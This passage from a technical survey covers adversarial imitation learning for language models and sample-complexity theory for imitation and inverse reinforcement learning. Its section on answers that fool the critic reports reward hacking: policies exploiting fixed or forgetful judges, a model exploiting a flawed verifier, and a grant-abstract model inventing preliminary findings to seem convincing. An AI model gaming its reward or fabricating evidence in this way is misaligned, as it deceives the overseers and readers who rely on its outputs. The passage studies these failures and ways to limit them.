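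Planning is infeasible even when the dynamics are known exactly. Llama 3, a language model from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which allows roughly $10^{10{,}460}$ different texts of 2,048 tokens. A backward pass over all of them is impossible, so the learner has to sample. Appending a token takes almost no computation, but choosing it requires running a large neural network, and the critic is another large network to run and train.

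Generating text also differs from driving a car or controlling a robot in that the model can't undo an action. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the usual argument for interaction, that the learner can practice recovering from its mistakes, doesn't obviously apply to a model that can only append text. A model that reasons before it answers can get around this by, for example, writing that an attempt came out too high and then trying something else.

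Behavioral cloning of text goes by the name of supervised fine-tuning.

### A critic that compares two answers

In November 2025, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, introduced relativistic adversarial reasoning optimization (RARO). Its policy reads a question $q$, writes some reasoning $z$ and then gives an answer $a$. The demonstrations contain only questions and answers, so maximum likelihood would have to add up all the reasoning that might lead to the expert's answer:

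$$\pi(a \mid q) = \sum_z \pi(a, z \mid q)$$

This sum has far too many terms to compute. RARO learns a reward $r(a,q)$ instead. If the policy maximizes this reward minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the best policy is

$$\pi(a \mid q) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid q)\, e^{r(a,q)/\beta}$$

This is the maximum-entropy formula with the original model as the starting point. The gradient of the likelihood is again an average over the expert's answers minus an average over the learner's. Cai and colleagues let $r$ be the probability that a critic labels the answer as the expert's. Following the gradient then amounts to training the critic by reinforcement learning, with one point for each correct label.

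Once the policy becomes good, a critic that receives one answer at a time can only guess whether it is the expert's, which makes the policy's reward very noisy. RARO's critic therefore receives the expert's answer and the policy's together. It reasons about them, then labels one as the expert's or declares a tie. The table gives the rewards for the two math tasks.

| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
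|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

A critic that is right with probability $p$ gets an average reward of $p$ by choosing between the two answers, so it does better by declaring a tie whenever $p$ is below 0.55. If the answers are equally good, the policy then gets 0.6 every time instead of 0 or 1 with equal probability.

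Each training step has four parts:

1. The policy writes several answers to each question.
2. The critic compares each one with the expert's answer, and its verdicts determine the policy's rewards.
3. The critic earns its own rewards on a batch of comparisons, half with new answers and half with answers from a store of old ones.
4. A single update improves both roles, because the same language model plays policy and critic.

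The update uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that favors outputs scoring above the average for the same prompt.

Cai and colleagues removed the components one at a time and tested each version on math problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The full method solved 41.3% of the problems. Accuracy fell to 35.4% without the store of old answers, 35.9% without the critic's reasoning, 36.9% without side-by-side comparison and 38.6% without ties. Fine-tuning solved 35.7%, so removing either of the first two components eliminated all or nearly all of the gain over fine-tuning. Using separate models for policy and critic gave 39.4%, which differs from the full method by less than the margin of error.

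### RARO against fine-tuning and a verifier

The experiments cover three tasks. In Countdown, the model combines four numbers to make 24, and the demonstrations are GPT-5's solutions to about 131,000 puzzles. DeepMath has about 103,000 varied math problems with their final answers. The poetry task uses about 40,000 published poems, for which GPT-5 wrote matching prompts. These datasets are thousands of times larger than the handful of demonstrations GAIL used for simulated robots.

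Besides fine-tuning, the baselines included three methods meant to learn more from the same data. "Rationalization" prompts the original model to write an explanation for each expert answer, then fine-tunes on both. Iterative direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to prefer the expert's answer over one of its own. The third method rewards reasoning that makes the expert's answer more probable. A verifier, which checks answers automatically, provided an upper reference point. The table gives results for models with 1.5 billion parameters on Countdown and 7 billion on the other tasks.

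| Method | Countdown, correct | DeepMath, correct | Poems preferred to the expert's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Rationalization | 12.5% | 48.6% | 5.1% |
| Iterative DPO | 40.4% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
| Reward for a probable expert answer | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with a verifier | 57.7% | 66.2% | |

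RARO came close to the verifier on Countdown but was nearly nine points behind it on DeepMath. The poetry result is harder to interpret because GPT-5 was the only judge. Rewards and scores on that task also fluctuated during training, although they rose overall.

On 16 graphics cards, a RARO training step took 15% longer than a step with a verifier on Countdown and 32% longer on DeepMath. RARO also needed more steps, since the critic has to learn to judge answers, which a verifier can already do. But using the trained critic to pick the best of 16 answers in a knockout tournament raised accuracy on DeepMath from 57.8% to 68.4%.

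### A separate and larger judge

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, October 2026) returned to a design closer to GAIL. Its method, reinforced adversarial learning (RAL), uses a judge that is given one answer at a time and does no reasoning. The judge is trained as an ordinary classifier, and the policy's reward is the probability the judge assigns to an answer being a reference answer. The judge is a separate model, so it can be larger than the policy. To keep the judge from getting too far ahead of the policy, training skips most of the judge's updates while its accuracy is above a threshold, such as 75%.

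A program could check the answers to three of the tasks, but RAL used the checker only for evaluation. The policy had to multiply two four-digit numbers, write an arithmetic expression in a code file, or work out a molecule's chemical formula from a line of text describing its structure. The scores are percentages, and those for the code task include partial credit for well-formed wrong answers.

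| Task | Reference answers | Policy parameters | Fine-tuning | RAL, judge of equal size | RAL, larger judge | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 20,000 | 0.6 billion | 0.5 | 86.1 | 94.9 | 93.8 |
| Arithmetic in code | 15,000 | 1.7 billion | 44.9 | 71.8 | 87.8 | 85.8 |
| Chemical formulas | 17,938 | 8 billion | 94.5 | 77.3 | 81.6 | 67.9 |

With a larger judge, RAL matched the verifier on the first two tasks and beat it on the third, though it trained for longer. Bou and colleagues suggest that it did better on the third because a judge can still score some wrong answers higher than others when all of the policy's attempts at a question fail, while a verifier gives no guidance.

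RAL used the simulator heavily. The multiplication run took 3,000 training steps with 1,024 answers each, or about 3.1 million answers. Each answer could be up to 2,048 tokens long, so counting each token as an environment step gives up to 6.3 billion steps.

RARO failed without critic reasoning and did much worse without side-by-side comparison, yet RAL works without either. Judge size may explain part of this, but RAL worked fairly well even with a judge no larger than the policy. RAL's reward is also a probability, so it can reflect small improvements that RARO's three verdicts would not. No experiment has compared the two methods on the same task with the same models.

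### Rewarding the steps of an argument

RARO and RAL score only the final answer. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (October 2025) describes R-AIRL, which learns from demonstrations with written-out reasoning and scores the reasoning itself. Its critic is an ordinary classifier that can rate every token, every fifteenth token or only the last one. The reward has the same log-odds form as in AIRL, but unlike AIRL's, the critic does not have the policy's probabilities built in.

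The experiments tested three models on three sets of questions, covering grade-school math, medicine and broad science. Rating only the last token worked best overall. It beat fine-tuning in seven of the nine combinations of model and question set, by 14 to 16 points on grade-school math but by less than two points elsewhere. More detailed rewards were less stable. With one model on grade-school math, accuracy was 85.8% when the critic rated only the last token and 38.4% when it rated every token.

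The learned reward can also choose among finished answers. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 samples beat a random pick in 26 of 27 settings. The largest gain, 17.4 points, raised the failed model from 38.4% to 55.7%, still below fine-tuning's 70.1%. But the rewards carried over to other data and improved the selection of a fine-tuned model's answers in all 18 combinations tested.

To test whether the reward could locate errors, the researchers inserted a single mistake into correct solutions and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. When every token was rated, the sharpest drop was within one token of the mistake in 48% to 66% of cases, compared with about 12% by chance. The inserted mistakes were changed numbers and swapped arithmetic operators, much like the corrupted examples used to train the critic, so errors that a model makes on its own may be harder to find.

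### Why fine-tuning can fall behind

In theory, none of this should beat fine-tuning. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that the contest between reward and policy is equivalent to maximum likelihood when transitions are deterministic, as they are in text. Swamy and colleagues prove related results for language models and note that sampling from the model can't create new information about the expert. One of their examples is a method that contrasts the expert's responses with the model's own. In its linear form, the contrast adds a term to the fine-tuning gradient that averages to zero, because probabilities always add up to 1:

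$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

The missing reasoning probably explains much of the gap in the experiments with RARO and RAL. Fine-tuning on bare answers teaches a model to answer immediately, while adversarial training lets it reason first, so the two methods train different kinds of policy. Fine-tuning scored only 0.5% on four-digit multiplication, which is very hard without working. On chemical formulas, where reasoning seems to matter less, fine-tuning beat RAL by 13 points. RARO's performance on Countdown also fits this explanation. Limited to 256 tokens, RARO scored 33.1%, below fine-tuning's 40.7%, but it matched fine-tuning at 512 tokens and reached 54.4% at 2,048.

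This is compatible with the theorems. RARO's derivation starts from the likelihood of the expert's answers, so adversarial training can be seen as a way to approach a maximum-likelihood solution that fine-tuning can't compute directly.

Limited model capacity could also matter. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that fine-tuning minimizes the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, which severely penalizes a model for giving almost no probability to something the expert wrote. A small model must then spread its probability over everything in the data. Other measures, such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence behind GAIL, can favor a model that imitates only part of the data but does so well. If limited capacity were the main reason for RARO's advantage, the advantage should shrink as models grow. On DeepMath, however, RARO's lead over the best baseline without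 a verifier grew from 3.6 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 8.2 at 7 billion. Larger models are also better critics, so this trend does not rule out an effect of capacity.

Swamy and colleagues found the most support for the idea that judging answers is easier than writing them. If a simple rule can recognize good answers, a model may need less data to learn the rule than to learn to write such answers. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that do well under simple rules. Their experiments used people's preferences between summaries, not expert demonstrations. The benefit of larger judges in RAL fits this explanation, but a larger judge also has knowledge that the policy lacks. Using one breaks an assumption of Swamy and colleagues' theorem, which requires policies and rewards to be equally expressive.

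A discriminator does not always learn to judge correctness easily, though. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to fix bugs using 22,000 human corrections. With a discriminator as the only source of reward, the model learned to make small edits like a person's, but its accuracy did not improve. Correctness is harder to see in the demonstrations than edit size. Multiplying the discriminator's score by a verifier's result raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept the edits small.

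Another explanation is that adversarial methods train the model on its own outputs, while fine-tuning trains it only to continue the expert's text. This can't be enough by itself, because the discriminator-only bug fixer trained on its own outputs without becoming more accurate. Iterative DPO also uses the model's own answers, and it did no better than fine-tuning on Countdown and worse on DeepMath. Swamy and colleagues also found evidence against explanations that rely only on this kind of sampling.

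R-AIRL's comparison with fine-tuning is fairer in one respect, because fine-tuning also used the expert's reasoning. But R-AIRL's critic also learns to treat the policy's reasoning as good if the final answer matches the expert's. When each question has one correct answer, this matching rule is close to having a verifier. Without the rule, a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on grade-school math fell from 56% to 31%.

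### Answers that fool the critic

A policy that maximizes a learned reward may find answers that score well without being good. In one experiment, Bou and colleagues asked a model for a plausible research abstract without naming a field. The reference abstracts were all biomedical. One version of the training used a fixed judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which was shown a real abstract beside each generated one and told that the real ones were biomedical. The policy's reward rose steadily, but 125 of its 128 final abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. With a judge that kept learning, nearly all the abstracts were biomedical, and their variety returned to about its original level.

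A critic can fail despite continued training if it forgets the policy's earlier answers. When Cai and colleagues removed RARO's store of old answers, the critic's rewards began to swing sharply after about 300 steps. They suggest that the policy was cycling through tricks that the critic no longer recognized. Eventually the critic rated every comparison a tie, and learning stopped.

Critics can also reward style instead of substance. In R-AIRL, when a critic was trained only to separate expert text from model text, its rewards had a correlation of just 0.18 with correctness and 0.28 with formatting. Matching final answers and adding corrupted expert solutions raised the correlation with correctness to 0.54 and lowered the correlation with formatting to 0.11. Rewards still rose in some runs without a lasting gain in accuracy, especially when the critic rated many tokens. Damani and colleagues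 limit such shortcuts by showing the discriminator only selected features of the text, such as a summary of a story's plot.

A learned critic can sometimes also keep a model from exploiting a flawed verifier. Damani and colleagues built a number puzzle with a deliberately flawed verifier. When trained on the verifier alone, the model exploited the flaw. Adding a discriminator raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, and the model rarely exploited the flaw.

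Resemblance to the expert can be the wrong goal. Bou and colleagues trained a model to write grant abstracts from a title alone, using about 20,000 real abstracts from the US National Institutes of Health. Biomedical experts who saw a real and a generated abstract side by side mistook the real one for the fake 55% of the time, compared with 44% before training. The margin of error was about nine points. As training went on, the model increasingly supported its hypotheses with preliminary findings, all of which were invented. The judge was given only the title and the abstract, so it could not detect that the findings were false. Bou and colleagues propose giving real research results to both the policy and the judge.

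## Proven requirements for demonstrations and simulator access

GAIL learned to run from about 200 recorded actions, while RARO trained on more than 100,000 puzzles and their answers. Neither experiment shows whether a better algorithm could have managed with less data. Theorems can show this, at least for the worst case. They bound an algorithm's loss, which is the expert's expected total reward minus the learner's. An upper bound guarantees that an algorithm's loss stays below some level on every task of a given kind. A lower bound shows that every algorithm loses at least a certain amount on some task.

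### Small environments with and without known dynamics

In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) proved both kinds of bound for tasks with $S$ states, $H$ steps and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The learner receives $N$ complete demonstrations. The expert may follow a different rule at every step, so its action in a state at step 3 gives no information about its action there at step 4.

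If the expert is deterministic and the learner has no simulator, behavioral cloning loses at most on the order of

$$\frac{SH^2}{N}$$

The lower bound is of the same order, so no algorithm can improve the rate with the same data. The bound still holds if the learner can instead query the expert during $N$ runs of its own policy, as DAgger does. DAgger's better guarantee assumes that the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes with little loss, which is impossible in the tasks used to prove this lower bound.

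These tasks also fill a gap in the earlier theory. Ross and Bagnell had shown quadratic growth for a learner with a given error rate, but on their example a clone makes no errors after a single demonstration.

With fully known dynamics and a deterministic expert, an algorithm called MIMIC-MD reduces the loss to the order of

$$\min\left\{ H\sqrt{\frac{S}{N}},\; \frac{SH^{3/2}}{N} \right\}$$

The table gives these rates for 100 states and 100 steps, ignoring constants.

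| Demonstrations | No simulator, $SH^2/N$ | Known dynamics, $H\sqrt{S/N}$ | Known dynamics, $SH^{3/2}/N$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 400 | 20 | 40 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 40,000 | 25 | 5 | 2.5 |

A policy can lose at most 100 over 100 steps, so the bound without a simulator guarantees nothing at 10,000 demonstrations. With known dynamics, the same number of demonstrations guarantees a loss of at most 10. Behavioral cloning would need 100,000 demonstrations for the same guarantee.

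Rajaraman and colleagues also showed that, even with known dynamics, the loss can't generally fall below the order of $SH/N$, which is 1 in the middle row. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) proves a lower bound of order $H^{3/2}/N$ for tasks with three or more states. The exponent of 3/2 on the horizon is therefore the best possible, but the right dependence on the number of states remains open. For an expert that acts at random, the 2020 analysis gives no better guarantee with known dynamics than without.

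These bounds can also be compared with those for ordinary reinforcement learning, where the learner receives the true reward but no demonstrations. The best possible rate in that setting is $\sqrt{H^3SA/N}$, where $A$ is the number of actions and $N$ the number of rollouts. With four actions, reaching a loss of 10 takes about 4 million rollouts. Rajaraman and colleagues conclude that a good teacher helps much more than a reward at each step.

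### Planning a way back

Without a simulator, compounding error starts in states that the demonstrations happen to miss. The learner has a chance of roughly $S/N$ of going wrong at each step, or about $St/N$ by step $t$. If it never recovers, the total loss is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \frac{St}{N} \approx \frac{SH^2}{2N}$$

To do better, the learner has to recover from its mistakes, which it can do if it knows the dynamics. For example, a driver who has left the road needs to know how the car responds to the steering wheel to work out a way back that no demonstration shows.

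MIMIC-MD uses the dynamics as follows:

1. It divides the demonstrations into two halves and copies the expert's action wherever the first half shows one.
2. It computes exactly how often each state comes up in runs that stay within this covered territory. This takes no further data, because both the actions and the dynamics are known.
3. It uses the second half to estimate where the expert goes in the remaining runs.
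4. It chooses actions for the uncovered states that bring the learner's visits as close as possible to the expert's.

The exponent of 3/2 follows from the third step. If a group of runs has total probability $m$, then $N$ demonstrations can estimate how those runs spread over $S$ states to within about $\sqrt{Sm/N}$. A method that estimates everything from data has $m = 1$ at every step, so its errors add up to $H\sqrt{S/N}$. MIMIC-MD only has to estimate the runs that have left the covered states. By step $t$, these runs have a total probability of about $St/N$, which gives an error of $S\sqrt{t}/N$. Summing over all steps gives $SH^{3/2}/N$.

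GAIL belongs with the methods that estimate everything from data. Rajaraman and colleagues write many imitation methods in a common form:

$$\min_\pi \max_r \; \big[\hat J_r(\pi_E) - J_r(\pi)\big]$$

Here $J_r(\pi)$ is the learner's expected total reward under $r$, and $\hat J_r(\pi_E)$ is an estimate of the expert's. GAIL computes this estimate by averaging over the demonstrations. With 40,000 demonstrations, the corresponding guarantee in the table is 5, twice MIMIC-MD's. This comparison is biased in GAIL's favor because it assumes the dynamics were learned perfectly from the rollouts.

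AIRL corresponds to a version that also assumes the expert is optimal. That assumption does not improve the worst case without a simulator, but it can help a great deal when the dynamics are known. In tasks with three states and a reward only at the last step, an algorithm that uses the assumption has a loss of order $1/N$, whatever the horizon $H$. Without the assumption, the loss must grow at least in proportion to $\sqrt H$.

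### When cloning avoids the quadratic growth

The 2020 lower bound depends on an expert that can change its rule at every step. Foster and colleagues asked what happens when the learner chooses from a set of policies $\Pi$ that contains the expert's. If the expert is deterministic and the clone maximizes the probability of its actions, the loss is at most on the order of

$$\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{N}$$

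where $R$ is the largest possible total reward. The learner needs no simulator.

Suppose there are four actions and, as before, 100 states, 100 steps and 10,000 demonstrations. If the policy follows the same rule at every step, there are $4^{100}$ possible policies, and the logarithm of that number is 139. The bound is then $100 \times 139 / 10{,}000$, or about 1.4. If the policy has a separate rule for every step, there are $4^{10{,}000}$ possible policies and the bound is 139, which guarantees nothing. One factor of $H$ comes from the total reward and the other from having to learn 100 separate rules. A neural network that uses the same weights throughout a run avoids most of the second factor.

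MIMIC-MD's guarantee of 10 also covers experts that change their rule at every step, so the figure of 1.4 for cloning does not show that cloning is better.

For deterministic experts with a reward at every step, Foster and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order $H/N$, so no method can improve on linear growth in $H$. For stochastic experts, the loss shrinks only as $1/\sqrt N$, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations.

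These results weaken the usual case for a simulator. Behavior cloning can avoid error that grows quadratically with the horizon without one, provided that $\Pi$ contains the expert's policy and the learner uses the same policy at every step. However, the bound is only useful if $\log|\Pi|$ is small. Later work has looked for benefits from interaction in tasks where one of these conditions fails.

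### Simple rewards and learned dynamics

A task can have a simple goal and still require a complicated policy. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, analyzed an algorithm that benefits from this difference. Their algorithm, MB-AIL, needs only demonstrations and rollouts from the start state. It repeats four steps:

1. The learner runs its current policy once and stores the result.
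2. It updates the reward to increase the gap between the expert and the learner's policies so far.
3. It keeps every dynamics model that explains the stored transitions almost as well as the best one does.
4. From these models and the available policies, it picks the combination with the highest total reward. This optimism leads it to try parts of the environment that the data doesn't yet rule out as good.

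The final policy is a random draw from all the policies used along the way. Li and colleagues assume that the true reward is in a set $\mathcal R$, that the true dynamics are in a set $\mathcal P$, and that the planning in step 4 is exact. With total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the algorithm comes within $\epsilon$ of the expert after about

$$N \approx \frac{\sigma_E^2\log|\mathcal R|}{\epsilon^2}\ \text{demonstrations}, \qquad K \approx \frac{1 + \sigma^2\big(d\log|\mathcal P| + \log|\mathcal R|\big)}{\epsilon^2}\ \text{rollouts}$$

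leaving out smaller terms. The variance of the expert's total reward is $\sigma_E^2$, and $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance for any policy. The number $d$ measures how many times a model can fit everything seen so far and still be wrong about the next state-action pair. Apart from logarithms, neither figure grows with the horizon.

The number of demonstrations needed depends on the set of rewards instead of the set of policies. If the reward is already known, the learner needs no demonstrations and the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. The complexity of the dynamics affects only the number of rollouts.

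Cloning has the advantage when the expert is deterministic but the environment is not. It needs about $\log|\Pi|/\epsilon$ demonstrations, because it only has to copy the expert's actions. Adversarial imitation must match how often the expert visits each state, and chance makes those frequencies vary between demonstrations. For a loss of 1% and the largest possible variance, 0.25, cloning needs about $100\log|\Pi|$ demonstrations and MB-AIL about $2{,}500\log|\mathcal R|$. MB-AIL needs fewer only if $\log|\mathcal R|$ is less than a twenty-fifth of $\log|\Pi|$.

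Learning can require many rollouts when the dynamics have no simple structure. Li and colleagues cite MB-TAIL, an earlier algorithm for small state spaces that achieves the $H^{3/2}$ rate for demonstrations without being given the dynamics. It needs on the order of $H^3S^2A/\epsilon^2$ rollouts. In the 100-state example with four actions, reducing the loss to 10 would take 10,000 demonstrations and 400 million rollouts, or 40 billion environment steps.

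Li and colleagues also prove lower bounds for every imitation algorithm. On one family of tasks, the number of demonstrations must be at least of order $\sigma^2/\epsilon^2$, and the number of rollouts must be at least of order

$$\frac{\sigma^2(\log|\mathcal P|)^2\,e^{-N}}{\epsilon^2}$$

They conclude that MB-AIL makes nearly optimal use of rollouts when demonstrations are limited. That claim is narrow because the bound contains the factor $e^{-N}$, which is already about two billionths with 20 demonstrations. The bound therefore soon stops requiring any interaction.

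The experiments used a neural-network version of MB-AIL and 64 demonstrations per task. OPT-AIL is an adversarial method that does not learn a dynamics model. The scores are averages over three training runs.

| Task | Cloning | GAIL | OPT-AIL | MB-AIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,857 | 3,212 | 3,439 | 3,451 | 3,609 |
| Walker | 2,697 | 3,777 | 4,238 | 4,170 | 4,637 |
| Humanoid | 343 | 1,614 | 2,014 | 5,816 | 5,885 |

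MB-AIL took about 60,000 environment steps on Hopper and 120,000 on Walker, while OPT-AIL took 210,000 and 320,000. These comparisons are fair because the final scores were close. On Humanoid, MB-AIL took 90,000 steps and OPT-AIL took 220,000, but OPT-AIL reached only a third of the expert's score.

To test whether rewards are simpler than policies, Li and colleagues shrank the reward and policy networks separately on the Walker task. Halving the width of the reward network barely changed the score, but cutting the policy network from 1,024 units per layer to 256 reduced it from 4,170 to 705. The result fits the theory, but other imitation methods have worked with 256-unit policies, so some of the drop may be specific to this implementation.

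### Asking the expert when the policy is too complex

*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, July 2026) studies learners that can't represent the expert's policy. It assumes that the learner can query the expert during training, as in DAgger but unlike in IRL.

An expert's policy can be complicated for reasons unrelated to reward. Suppose two actions are equally good in each of 100 states, and the expert has an arbitrary habit of choosing one of them. These habits can be combined in $2^{100}$ ways, but every combination has the same value function, which gives the expected future reward of each action. A learner that knows the value function doesn't need to learn which of the two actions the expert chooses in each state.

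The algorithm that Viano and colleagues propose, OVI, learns one time step at a time:

1. It runs the policies already learned for earlier steps and asks the expert for an action in each state it reaches.
2. From a set $\mathcal Q$ of candidate value functions, it picks the one under which the expert's actions beat the learner's by the most.
3. It makes the actions that this function rates highly more likely, returns to step 2 several times, and averages the resulting policies.
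4. It moves on to the next time step.

If $\mathcal Q$ contains the expert's value function, OVI comes within $\epsilon$ of the expert after a number of queries of order

$$\frac{H^5 Q_{\max}^4\,\log A\,\log|\mathcal Q|}{\epsilon^4}$$

where $Q_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward. The bound doesn't depend on the complexity of the expert's policy, but it is very large. For 100 steps, a total reward of at most 1 and a loss of 0.1, it comes to $10^{14}$ queries even before the logarithms. A variant needs on the order of $10^8$ queries but does not reduce the number of rollouts.

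Fixed demonstrations can't replace the queries. Viano and colleagues construct two-step tasks with only two candidate value functions, one of which is correct. Any algorithm that learns from demonstrations alone still needs a number of them proportional to the number of states divided by $\epsilon$. When two actions have equal value, the learner can't tell from the value function which one the expert would take, and the wrong one can lead to states that no demonstration covers.

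Knowing the exact reward is not enough either. In the two-button hall from the discussion of AIRL, a learner might know that room A is worth 1 without knowing which button leads there. If a building has 1,000 such halls, each wired in its own way, the learner has to press a button or ask the expert in most of them. Viano and colleagues prove that this takes a number of rounds proportional to the number of states divided by $\epsilon$. This is compatible with MB-AIL's guarantee, because that guarantee depends on the number of possible wirings through $\log|\mathcal P|$. The result does not apply to language models, whose dynamics are known.

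In experiments on four small control tasks, the expert was a network with 64 units per layer, and the learners had between 2 and 64. DAgger and OVI each used ten rounds of queries, and cloning used ten demonstrations. All three performed well with 64 units, but cloning and DAgger got worse as the learner's network shrank, while OVI still did well with two units per layer. In an artificial task with many equally good policies, OVI's reward approached the expert's much faster than DAgger's did, although OVI's behavior never came to resemble the expert's.

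### Likelihood, luck and faster rates

Written in terms of rewards, with an entropy bonus of weight $\beta$, the min-max problem behind maximum-entropy IRL and GAIL is

$$\min_r \Big[ \underbrace{\max_\pi \big(J_r(\pi) + \beta H(\pi)\big)}_{J^*(r)} - \hat J_r(\pi_E) \Big]$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the causal entropy. Maximum-likelihood IRL instead makes the expert's recorded actions as probable as possible. In May 2026, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* related the two objectives exactly. For any one demonstration,

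$$\underbrace{-\beta\sum_t \log \pi_r(a_t\mid s_t)}_{\text{likelihood loss}} = \underbrace{J^*(r) - \sum_t r(s_t,a_t)}_{\text{min-max loss}} + \underbrace{\sum_t \Big(V(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb E\big[V(s')\mid s_t,a_t\big]\Big)}_{\text{luck}}$$

The last sum, which also includes luck in the starting state, is positive when the expert's actions turned out better than average. With unlimited data, good and bad luck cancel, so the two methods are equivalent. They are also equivalent on any amount of data if the transitions and starting state are deterministic, because there is no luck. With random transitions and a finite number of demonstrations, they can give different results.

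Suppose a red button leads to room A half the time, a blue button leads there nine times in ten, and both otherwise lead to room B. The expert doesn't care about the rooms and presses each button five times in ten demonstrations. On average, seven of the ten would end in room A, but by chance eight do. The only feature is being in room A.

Min-max IRL has to match the 80%, which came from luck rather than the expert's preference, so its policy presses blue 75% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, this requires a weight of 2.75 on room A. Maximum likelihood uses only the expert's button presses and gives room A a weight of 0.

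Min-max IRL has a computational advantage, though. When rewards are weighted sums of features, its objective is convex even with random transitions, so it has no poor local solutions. The likelihood objective may not be convex when transitions are random. Nobody knows whether any method can be both statistically optimal and computationally practical in that setting, even with few states.

Earlier theory for IRL gave errors that shrink as $1/\sqrt n$ with $n$ demonstrations and grow with the square of the horizon. For a reward with a finite number of weights, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* improves the $1/\sqrt n$ rate to $1/n$. The theorem bounds the squared error in the weights and the excess Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's trajectories and the learner's, relative to the best available weights. It assumes bounded features, a positive entropy weight, enough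 demonstrations, and that every change in the weights changes behavior. The expert doesn't have to fit the model exactly. Since the method must compute $J^*(r)$, the learner needs known dynamics or an exact planner.

If the expert does fit the model and transitions are deterministic, the excess divergence for large $n$ is about $d/2n$. For Pittsburgh's taxi drivers, the road network was deterministic and the model had 22 weights, so 1,850 training trips would leave a divergence of about 0.006 if the model had described the drivers exactly. No algorithm could estimate the weights at a better rate, because the lower bound on their squared error also shrinks as $d/n$.

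The limit on lost reward shrinks more slowly than the divergence, in proportion to its square root. By a standard inequality, a divergence of 0.006 limits the loss to about 5% of the range of possible total rewards, and reducing that limit to 0.5% would take 100 times as many trips. This agrees with the $1/\sqrt N$ rate that Foster and colleagues found for experts that act at random, as maximum-entropy experts do.

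Cloning can also achieve a divergence of order $d/n$ if $d$ numbers describe the expert's policy. The choice between cloning and IRL then depends on whether the policy or the reward is simpler. In Pittsburgh, 22 weights determined the turn probabilities at each of 300,000 road segments for every destination, and describing those probabilities directly would have taken far more numbers. The paper contains no experiments, so it is still unclear how closely practical algorithms follow these rates.

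### Recovering every possible reward

Most of these bounds concern how well the learner performs, not whether it recovers the reward. In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) try to recover the feasible set, which contains every reward that explains the expert's behavior. Their learner can sample a next state from any state-action pair and ask for the expert's action in any state.

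The error measure is the Hausdorff distance between the true and estimated sets of rewards. Each reward in either set is matched to the closest reward in the other, and the distance is the largest gap between any reward and its match. The gap between two rewards is their biggest difference at any state, action and step. A small distance therefore means that every true reward has a close match in the estimated set, which contains no reward far from all the true ones.

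Any algorithm that achieves an error of $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ needs, in the worst case, on the order of

$$\frac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2}\left(\log\frac1\delta + S\right)$$

queries. Querying every pair equally often is enough to match this bound, up to logarithms. The widget shop has six possible stock levels and three possible orders. For a week of trading, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 5.6 million queries, ignoring constants.

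Most of this cost comes from estimating the dynamics. Every feasible reward has the form

$$r_t(s,a) = V_t(s) - \mathbb E\big[V_{t+1}(s')\mid s,a\big] - \big(\text{a penalty if the expert never takes } a\big)$$

where $V$ can be as large as $H$. With $n$ samples of a state-action pair, the error in its next-state probabilities is about $\sqrt{S/n}$, and multiplying by $V$ can increase it to $H\sqrt{S/n}$. Bringing this below $\epsilon$ takes $H^2S/\epsilon^2$ samples for each of the $SAH$ combinations of state, action and step, or $H^3S^2A/\epsilon^2$ in total. From the expert, the learner only has to find out which actions it ever takes.

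Restricting the reward to depend only on the state, as AIRL does, can make the problem much less stable. Suppose one action leads to a good state with probability 51% and another with probability 50%, and the expert takes the first because it prefers that state. If the learner estimates the first probability as 49%, it has to conclude that the expert prefers to avoid the state. When the reward can also depend on the action, a small bonus for the expert's action is enough to explain the choice, and the estimated set of rewards stays close to the true one.

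Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, study learners that can't query every state. They measure error as the difference between the values two rewards give to each state, averaged over the states a policy visits. A mistake in a state the policy almost never visits therefore adds little to the error.

| Access | What the learner needs | Where the reward is accurate |
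|---|---|---|
| Queries of any state-action pair, and of the expert in any state | Samples of every pair | At every state, action and step |
| Rollouts, with the expert's action in the states reached | Exploration of the environment | On average, along the path of any policy |
| A fixed dataset with the expert's actions | Data covering the states that a chosen policy visits | On average, along that policy's path |

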